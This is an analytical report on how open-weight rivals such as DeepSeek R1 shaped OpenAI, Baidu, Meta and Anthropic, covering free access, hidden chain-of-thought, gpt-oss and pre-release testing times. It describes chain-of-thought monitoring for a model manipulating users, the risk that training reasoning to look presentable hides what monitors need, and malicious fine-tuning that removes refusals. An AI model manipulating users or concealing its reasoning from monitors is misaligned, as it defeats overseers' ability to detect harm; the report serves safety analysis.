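| 17 January | Altman says o3-mini will come to ChatGPT and the API, without mentioning free users |
| 20 January | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and offers the model on its free chat site |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users |
| 24 January | DeepSeek's app has about 1 million downloads |
| 26 January | Altman promises Plus subscribers 100 o3-mini queries a day |
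| 27 January | The app has 2.6 million downloads and leads the US App Store; technology shares fall |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini, free to try, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's 'o3-mini' is free for all users* reproduces the promise that Altman introduced as "big news" on 23 January. The download figures come from Economy Middle East. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop as China's DeepSeek AI model hits tech shares* (2025).

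The promise came before the market fell and before the app reached the top of the download chart, so neither event could have caused it. R1 itself could have. The three days between its release and the promise were enough time for OpenAI to decide who would get a model that was already finished, and OpenAI's staff could see how good R1 was before the public noticed.

Free access might also have come without R1. o3-mini cost 93% less per token than o1, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*, so OpenAI could better afford to give some of it away. But low cost can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI said o3-mini kept the low cost of its predecessor, o1-mini, which free users never got. When OpenAI launched o1-mini in September 2024, it said it planned to offer the model to free users, but it gave no date and had not done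 so four months later. R1 may have prompted OpenAI to act on that earlier intention.

Altman gave no reason in his post, and the earlier plan was for a different model and had no date. The evidence that R1 caused the free access is therefore "dated only".

After the market fall, OpenAI changed one term, the daily limit for Plus subscribers. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, when is ChatGPT o3-mini coming out?* (2025) reports that on 26 January Altman promised them 100 queries a day. Five days later they got 150. OpenAI compared the new limit with the 50 messages a day it had allowed for o1-mini and did not explain the increase over Altman's figure. DeepSeek's popularity is an obvious possible reason, but OpenAI may have just found that it had spare computing capacity.

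### GPT-5 for free users

The evidence is better for OpenAI's next promise. CNN (2025) reported that on 12 February Altman announced free users would get unlimited access to GPT-5, while subscribers would get a "higher level of intelligence". Subscribers would therefore pay for better answers rather than more use.

A month later, Altman told Stratechery that DeepSeek had been a "wake-up call". He said it had convinced him to "really think differently about what we put in the free tier", and gave GPT-5 as the result. The promise is therefore graded "stated and dated", unlike any of the launch dates or price cuts above.

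Altman's account is still open to some doubt. The interviewer had just suggested that DeepSeek looked impressive to free users because OpenAI had kept its reasoning models from them, and Altman may have agreed partly because the explanation was neat. But agreeing meant admitting that a rival had exploited a gap OpenAI had left, and that unflattering admission makes his account somewhat more credible.

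### Baidu drops its subscription

The Chinese search company Baidu announced on 13 February that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free on 1 April. Premium features had cost up to 59.9 yuan ($8.20) a month, according to CNN. On 16 March, ahead of the April date, Baidu released two new models, Ernie 4.5 and the reasoning model Ernie X1, both free to individual users, as Yicai Global's *Baidu Launches Free Ernie Bot, New Reasoning Model to Rival GPT, DeepSeek-R1* reported.

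Caixin's *DeepSeek’s Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025) attributes Baidu's decision to make its chatbot free to competition from DeepSeek's free chatbot. Baidu cited the falling cost of running its models, according to Lim's *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (2025). Lower costs explain why Baidu could afford to drop the fee, but they don't explain as well why it decided to do so less than four weeks after R1's release, since it could have cut the fee gradually.

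On an earnings call later in February, an analyst mentioned DeepSeek and asked Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, about the reasons for the free chatbot and the plan to publish Ernie 4.5's weights. In the transcript, *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Li credits DeepSeek with a lesson about open-sourcing. He had said earlier in the call that both decisions would make more people aware of what Ernie could do, but he did not tie the free chatbot to DeepSeek. The grade for free access is therefore "dated only".

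Baidu also faced competition from closed developers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was more popular than Ernie Bot, and Lim describes a Chinese price war that had started in 2024. DeepSeek probably hastened the end of Baidu's subscription, but Baidu was losing users to ByteDance and might have ended it soon anyway.

### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model generates as it works towards an answer. It may include abandoned attempts and corrections. R1 showed users the whole chain of thought, while OpenAI's o1 showed only a model-written summary.

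OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid the original chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor it, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to keep the text polite or within company policy. Without that training, the text may contain things a company would not want to show its customers. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes the last phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning.

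The worry about rivals was reasonable. Training a model on another model's chain of thought gives it examples of the steps to an answer, which final answers alone don't provide. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and reported that the versions with 32 and 70 billion weights performed about as well as o1-mini (DeepSeek, 2025).

DeepSeek also allowed anyone to train on R1's output. This openness put pressure on OpenAI that a free app alone would not have. Once rivals could legally learn from R1's complete reasoning, OpenAI gained less by hiding its own models' reasoning, though hiding it still helped wherever those models reasoned better than R1.

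### A longer summary

On 31 January, the day o3-mini launched, Altman and colleagues answered questions on Reddit. When someone asked whether OpenAI would let users see all of a model's thinking, Altman promised a "much more helpful and detailed version" soon and credited R1 with changing their minds ("credit to r1 for updating us"), according to the blog of the headset maker VIVE.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more guarded. He wrote that showing the whole chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation", but that at least the most committed users wanted it, so OpenAI would look for a balance (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). Altman also said in the session that he would like to lower the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus over time (Thurrott, *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on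 OpenAI*), but he didn't link that to DeepSeek.

OpenAI made the change within a week. Free and paying users of o3-mini could now see a more detailed account of the model's reasoning, but still not the raw text. OpenAI told TechRadar (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*) that the model reviews its chain of thought after writing it, removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas. It can also translate the result into the user's language. OpenAI said it kept the original hidden because it was hard to understand, and did not mention the concern about copying that Weil had raised days before.

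Some users complained that the new version still showed only a summary of the model's reasoning. TechRadar's editor had criticised o3-mini a few days earlier for showing so little, and preferred the new version to the old one.

Altman named R1 as the reason and OpenAI acted afterwards, so this change is "stated and dated".

DeepSeek had been showing a model's reasoning since November 2024, when it put a preview of R1 on the web. *Reasoning Revealed* describes the preview as free, with a limit of 50 messages a day, and about as good as o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. OpenAI kept its models' reasoning hidden for more than two months after that, so competition from a model with visible reasoning was evidently not enough to change the policy. By the end of January DeepSeek had published the weights and won a mass audience, and Altman's remarks to Stratechery suggest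 the audience mattered more than the weights. He said that by hiding the chain of thought OpenAI had left room for somebody else to have a "viral moment".

OpenAI gave up little, and R1 did not lead closed developers to publish their models' raw reasoning in the longer run. According to Willison, they were still encrypting it in August 2026.

### What changes for safety

Free access means many more people use a model in its first days. OpenAI said it had assessed o3-mini's risks with the same approach as o1's, including tests by outsiders, so there is no sign that it tested less because free users were getting the model. But with the same amount of testing, more users will discover more failures in public.

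Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 similar conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01). If the public holds ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day. The developer can learn of the problem quickly and fix it. Usage limits also help, because they slow down anyone searching for a way past the safeguards.

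Jackson notes that visible reasoning can help researchers find errors and biases in a model. A summary is much less useful for this than the original reasoning, particularly when OpenAI has removed unsafe content from it, because safety researchers would most want to read those passages. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the summary leaves out a step that affected the answer.

If OpenAI showed a model's full reasoning, rivals could copy the model's abilities more cheaply, perhaps without its safeguards. Knowing that customers would read every line, OpenAI would also be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which might then stop revealing what the company wanted to monitor. Showing users an edited copy avoids that temptation but requires them to trust the editing. Outside researchers can read R1's reasoning in full, but what they learn from it may not apply to OpenAI's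 models.

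## Open-weight models from closed developers

A mainly closed developer that worries about rivals' free open-weight models can respond by publishing one of its own, called a counter-release.

Open models that a company already published as a side line don't count as responses to later rivals. Google's Gemma is the clearest example. It is older than R1: Google published a technical report on it in 2024, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example of how companies tested open models at the time. Gemma may have been a reply to Meta, whose Llama, Krywko notes, had helped make open weights popular in 2023. But when Google publishes a new Gemma after a strong Chinese release, it is continuing something it was doing anyway. Only an unusual change, such as a much larger model or a looser licence, would suggest a response.

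### OpenAI's route to gpt-oss

OpenAI had considered an open model long before DeepSeek became a threat. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduces it. OpenAI released no open-weight language model for almost three years after Altman sent it.

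| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2022 | Altman proposes an open model to OpenAI's board |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 31 January 2025 | Altman says OpenAI has been "on the wrong side of history" |
| March 2025 | Altman announces an open-weight model |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman postpones it to later in the summer |
| 11 July 2025 | Altman postpones it again, with no new date; Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 |
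| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |

Altman made the "wrong side of history" remark in the Reddit session where he also promised a fuller view of o3-mini's reasoning. He was answering a question about releasing model weights (Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI was discussing it and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also reported. He did not commit to a release, but two months later he announced an open-weight model.

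The announcement also made commercial sense. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Fortune (2025) that businesses liked open models because they could move them between cloud platforms or run them on their own machines. He also thought an open model could make OpenAI's paid services more appealing to business customers.

Altman first planned to release OpenAI's open-weight model in early summer. In June he moved the release to later in the summer, citing a breakthrough by the research team (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI delays open-weight model launch to later this summer*). He called the result "unexpected and quite amazing" but never explained it (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). In July he postponed the launch again for safety tests.

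OpenAI finally released two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model beats o3-mini on the main benchmarks and comes close to o4-mini, which OpenAI had launched less than four months earlier.

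Users can also see the models' full chain of thought, which OpenAI still hides in its closed models. As with o1, OpenAI avoided training the models to make this text presentable, and it advised developers to filter or summarise the text before showing it to customers.

### Proactive or a reply?

OpenAI told reporters that gpt-oss was a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) says it was clearly a strategic response to growing open-source competition. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* interprets it as an attempt to compete with rivals, particularly Chinese ones.

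These accounts are compatible, since users wanted open models partly because DeepSeek and others had shown them good ones. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have released gpt-oss in 2025 without those rivals. The idea of releasing an open model had been around since 2022, so the prior-plan test doesn't rule out other causes altogether. But OpenAI had not acted on the idea, and Altman's change of mind became public eleven days after R1. The 2022 plan was also intended to deal with open competitors.

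Altman's statement at the launch fits this reading. He said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". He would have had little reason to stress the country if the leading alternatives had not been Chinese. But he did not name DeepSeek as the reason for the release, so on the scale used for the other cases the evidence is graded "dated only", though it is about as strong as evidence in that grade can be.

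Goldman also notes that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models on benchmarks, saying it would leave that to others. But OpenAI published such comparisons the same day in its safety documents. There, a strong showing by Chinese models helped its case, because releasing gpt-oss would add little risk if they already matched it on dangerous skills.

OpenAI limited what it gave away. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed before the launch that the models' architecture used only publicly known components, so competitors could learn little about OpenAI's best systems. OpenAI did give away a model close to its paid o4-mini, but observers already expected GPT-5 that month, and customers who wanted OpenAI's best model would still have to pay.

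### Did Kimi K2 cause the July delay?

On 10 July, reports said OpenAI would launch its open-weight model the following week. A day later, Altman confirmed that this had been the plan but delayed the launch indefinitely, writing that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the bar was high because "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

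Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the same day as Altman's post. Some people online concluded that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone, though Gizmodo found no confirmation of this. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, likewise saw the delay as a sign of OpenAI's difficulty in keeping pace with Chinese open models. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of those competitors, as the article itself discloses.)

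One detail gives the Kimi theory some support. Before the delay, reports described the model as about equal to o3-mini, and the larger of the two models OpenAI released was better than that. OpenAI might have used the extra weeks to improve it. But the early description was second-hand, and it fits the smaller model fairly well.

Otherwise the theory is weak. OpenAI launched 25 days after the postponement, which is too little time to build a rival to a model with about a trillion weights. Waiting also meant facing stronger competition, because Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking in the meantime. A company worried about comparisons would have done better to launch as planned and hope for a few days of attention.

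There is also evidence that OpenAI did run more safety tests. According to the model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with an updated version of R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking partway through because they had just come out. Kimi K2 was released on 11 July, so at least some of the testing took place during the delay.

The outside review of the tests may also help explain the length of the delay. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. If that period began on Monday 14 July, it ended on 31 July, five days before the release. But METR does not date its review, so the timing may be a coincidence.

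Yuchen Jin offered a third explanation in a post that Gizmodo quotes. He had heard that OpenAI found a "big issue" just before release. He called the reason absurd and would not reveal it. If he was right, the problem could have been a safety failure or an ordinary defect.

Nobody verified Altman's explanation for the June delay, and a company has an interest in attributing its delays to caution. The July explanation is better supported, since OpenAI published the tests and outsiders reviewed the method. Kimi K2 probably affected the schedule slightly, because it gave the testers another model to run.

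### Estimating what an attacker could do

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer change the safeguards, watch for misuse or cut off customers. Training the model to refuse harmful requests also offers little protection, because anyone with the skill can remove the refusals with further training.

Companies had usually tested open models by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues call this a key flaw because a determined attacker would change the model first. They therefore fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might and measured the result, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

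They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That is a generous budget for modifying a model, since it is of the same order as the cost of the original training run. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

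The fine-tuning had two parts, both using reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards the model for a desired kind of answer:

1. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. They trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. The biology version practised with specialist questions and a web browser, and the cyber version with 264 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions.

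OpenAI had also tried to make the model less dangerous by filtering its original training data and roughly halving the amount of certain biological material. This had no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Since neither refusals nor this filtering would stop a skilled attacker, OpenAI's decision to release the model depended on whether the modified version was capable enough to be dangerous.

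OpenAI asked whether the modified model reached "High" capability under its safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would add much to the dangerous knowledge that existing open models had already made freely available.

For the first question, the main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High". The table gives the fine-tuned model's results.

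| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, but others match it on several tests |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above the updated R1 with browsing |
| Cyberattack tests | Worse or no better | No comparison in the paper |

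The one-point lead over o3 comes from a near-final checkpoint. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 leads on that test too.

Cyber training made little difference. The original model never refused the security tasks, so the researchers gained nothing by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without help. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching code in private, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

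OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either area.

### What the outside reviewers could check

Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

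METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It counts eight of those 17 as implemented and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed. In the urgent one, METR asked OpenAI to explain what a model has to do to count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance but would not share them.

Being "below o3" is reassuring only if o3 was safely below "High", and METR thought o3 was close. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistakes in laboratory procedures. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers the real difficulties of laboratory work imperfectly. Of the four tests, that would have left only the ones on which o3 beat the experts. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

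OpenAI added a new test of a similar skill, using procedures that had never been online. All the models, including o3 and the modified gpt-oss, also scored below the expert threshold of 36.4% on this test. The conclusion therefore did not rest on the doubtful benchmark alone, but outsiders still couldn't check where OpenAI had set its limit.

METR reviewed the method, not the decision to release the weights. Its non-disclosure agreement let OpenAI approve its account of the review. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the paper's draft and published versions. OpenAI also left some attackers out of the test, such as people who might misuse a model that a biology start-up had retrained at great expense for legitimate research and then published.

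### Comparing a model with those already public

The answer to OpenAI's second question was that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already freely available but would not advance it significantly. This is a judgement of marginal risk, the increase in danger over what people can already get. The reasoning makes sense to a point, because withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally useful one.

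Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that such comparisons can mislead without a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. OpenAI's baseline had a known fault because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the Chinese models, and so underestimated what an attacker could get from the Chinese models. This error made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which counted against releasing it.

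The test scores may also leave out differences that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, or in how often they make things up. For example, a model that fits on one chip is easier to run than Kimi K2, even if it knows no more.

A more serious problem is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose five developers, one after another, each release a model that scores four points higher on dangerous skills than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss using its "High" threshold.

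Marginal risk also gives each developer an excuse that depends on the least careful of the others. When Moonshot and Alibaba released their models in July 2025, the measured marginal risk of gpt-oss fell, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. (Some safety frameworks have adjustment clauses based on similar reasoning.)

Open competition thus affected safety in two opposite ways here. It led OpenAI to publish weights that it would probably have kept private, and so to accept a risk it could not undo. But OpenAI then postponed the launch to run more tests, launched about three weeks late, and gave outsiders an unusual amount of detail about the tests.

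The method may be less useful for the next release. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that developers would need new techniques, such as models that resist harmful fine-tuning. If a model fails the first test, its developer could argue for releasing it only by comparing it with its rivals.

OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content. Cisco tested them in conversation, reasoning that anyone can deploy them that way regardless of what OpenAI recommends. The latest entries in OpenAI's release list, from late September to 4 November 2026, include several closed models but no new open-weight ones.

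### Baidu and Meta change course

Baidu changed its position more sharply than OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would publish the weights of Ernie 4.5, and it did so at the end of June. Li's dated remark about the lesson Baidu had learned from DeepSeek is better evidence of a response to open models than there is for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Baidu also had less to lose, since it was already behind ByteDance.

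Meta first moved in the opposite direction, from open models to a closed one. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would also include new open models.

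Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. It is a small model for agents that can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, to compete better with Chinese rivals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In an essay published the same day, he defended distillation and warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments (ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026)).

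Kimi K3 can't have given Meta the idea of releasing open models, because Zuckerberg had promised them three months before K3 launched. Chinese models in general may have given Meta the idea, but it had other reasons too. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites the rising cost of running AI and demand from businesses for control over their models. The link between K3 and Muse Glimmer is therefore only "inferred by commentators".

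Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said that the company's larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, would get an open-weight version too. That would make a much stronger model openly available. Zuckerberg had made only a general promise in April, without saying which models would be open. After Glimmer came out, 0dev's *Meta Teases Upcoming Release of Open Weights for Muse Spark* still described the weights as upcoming. It is unclear whether Meta has published them since.

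### Anthropic keeps its weights

Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. In the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights. The letter was dated 24 July, and 235 companies signed it, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI signed late, and its president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune (2026) the day before the letter that he did not support a ban.

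Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. According to Willison's summary, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he warned of their misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. The letter had defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic's safety argument also serves its commercial interest, since distillation lets rivals copy its models cheaply, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

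Signing a letter is much easier than releasing a model. Latent Space (2026) remarked that week that only Moonshot was likely to release open weights. Anthropic had faced the same open rivals as OpenAI since R1. It released no open-weight model in response and still had the coding business that those rivals were trying to take.

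## How long models are tested before release

Closed developers don't regularly publish how long they test their models, so it is hard to tell whether competition from open models has shortened testing. Their system cards describe tests and results at length but often omit the dates. Most public figures cover only the work of external evaluators.

### Four meanings of "testing time"

People use the phrase for at least four different lengths of time:

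- Internal testing: the time the developer's own staff spend testing the model.
- Access: the days on which an external evaluator can use the model, which is the testing window in the strict sense.
- Working time: the days on which the evaluator actually runs tests and studies the results.
- Checkpoint gap: the time between the version the evaluator tested and the launch.

Internal testing is the hardest to measure because it has no clear beginning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its limits, before letting its own staff use Astra. It wrote several more tests after training ended. The card doesn't give the total time spent on this work.

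Figures for external testing also vary, even for the same work. OpenAI writes in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. Both may be right, since three weeks contain 15 weekdays, but neither explains how it counted.

The two figures also don't show how close the tested model was to the one customers got. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested a pre-release version too. BusinessGhana reported that the foundation called the public o3 "a different model", tuned for chat and product use.

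METR published an unusually exact timeline of its testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI launched on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

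METR describes the testing period as two weeks, but the draft came ten days after METR first had access, seven days after it got the final version and two days after it heard about the bug. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's testing time.

### The published figures

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators have made public. Chen had Claude do the research, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The entries for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match those documents. Like Chen's paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

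The table relies on Chen for most models up to GPT-5.5. Its last column converts each period to weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model and launch date | External tester | Published time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
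| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch | About 50 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 17 |
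| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 up to the draft report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

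The drop from months to days between GPT-4o and o1-preview partly reflects a change in who was testing. GPT-4o's outside testers were red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. OpenAI gave them various versions from early March until late June 2024, six weeks after launch, but nobody has published how long any one of them had access. METR spent its six days with o1-preview on a single run through a set of tests.

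Following one evaluator's work with one developer gives a fairer comparison. METR had six days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, seven in February 2025, two or three weeks in April and three weeks in August, then two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had less than a week for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. CAISI, its American counterpart, had a one-week window for both Opus models.

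The testing windows in these series are short but do not steadily shrink. The series also include too few models to separate a trend from differences between the models. For example, GPT-5 was a major release, whereas METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small improvement on it.

The time between testing and release can be longer than the test itself. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI launched the model two weeks later. OpenAI therefore had time to act on the results, but also to change the model after SecureBio had finished.

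No testing duration seems to be public for several recent models. METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol but did not say how long METR had access to it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, but none of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Other organisations tested Astra before launch, so a model's absence from that list does not mean it went untested. Google has disclosed the least. Chen found a duration for only one of its models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it was given only as "a number of weeks".

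### What testers told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article.

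Testers sometimes had less than a week for a new OpenAI model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that the tests had also become less thorough and that OpenAI was devoting less time and fewer resources to reducing the risks. Drawing on the same account, Borgmann adds in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* that testers often worked on earlier versions instead of the final model.

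When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI launched o3, the first model under the new version, a few days after the story. A framework can set out which dangers a company tests for, but that does not answer the complaint that staff had too few days to test.

The published figures support the testers' account of outside testing. Before the story appeared, METR had been given six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's use of earlier checkpoints is also documented, for both GPT-4.5 and o3. The claims about OpenAI's own staff are harder to check because they come from anonymous sources and OpenAI has published no comparable dates. Using GPT-4 as the baseline also makes the fall in testing time look as large as possible, since no later model in Chen's compilation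 had close to six months.

Outlets that retold the story differ on which rivals OpenAI was racing. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) cites open-weight developers such as DeepSeek.

Testers made similar complaints fifteen months later, in July 2026, when some told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that researchers often share one access point with a usage cap, and reach the cap before they can finish a large test. These accounts came from several organisations, not only from OpenAI's testers, but Axios doesn't say how many days testers had for any particular model.

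### What evaluators lose when time is short

Much of an evaluator's work is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it isn't capable enough, or because the evaluator's software gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too early. The evaluator has to read the failed attempts, fix what can be fixed and try again. When time runs out, the score shows only that the model can do at least this much, but someone deciding whether it is safe to release needs to know the most it could do.

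When METR tested o1-preview, small improvements to METR's scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps, raised the model's performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended. METR reported that o1-preview and o1-mini had done no better than the best public model it had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

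METR similarly warned that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort to draw out the model's abilities, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. METR added that capability testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

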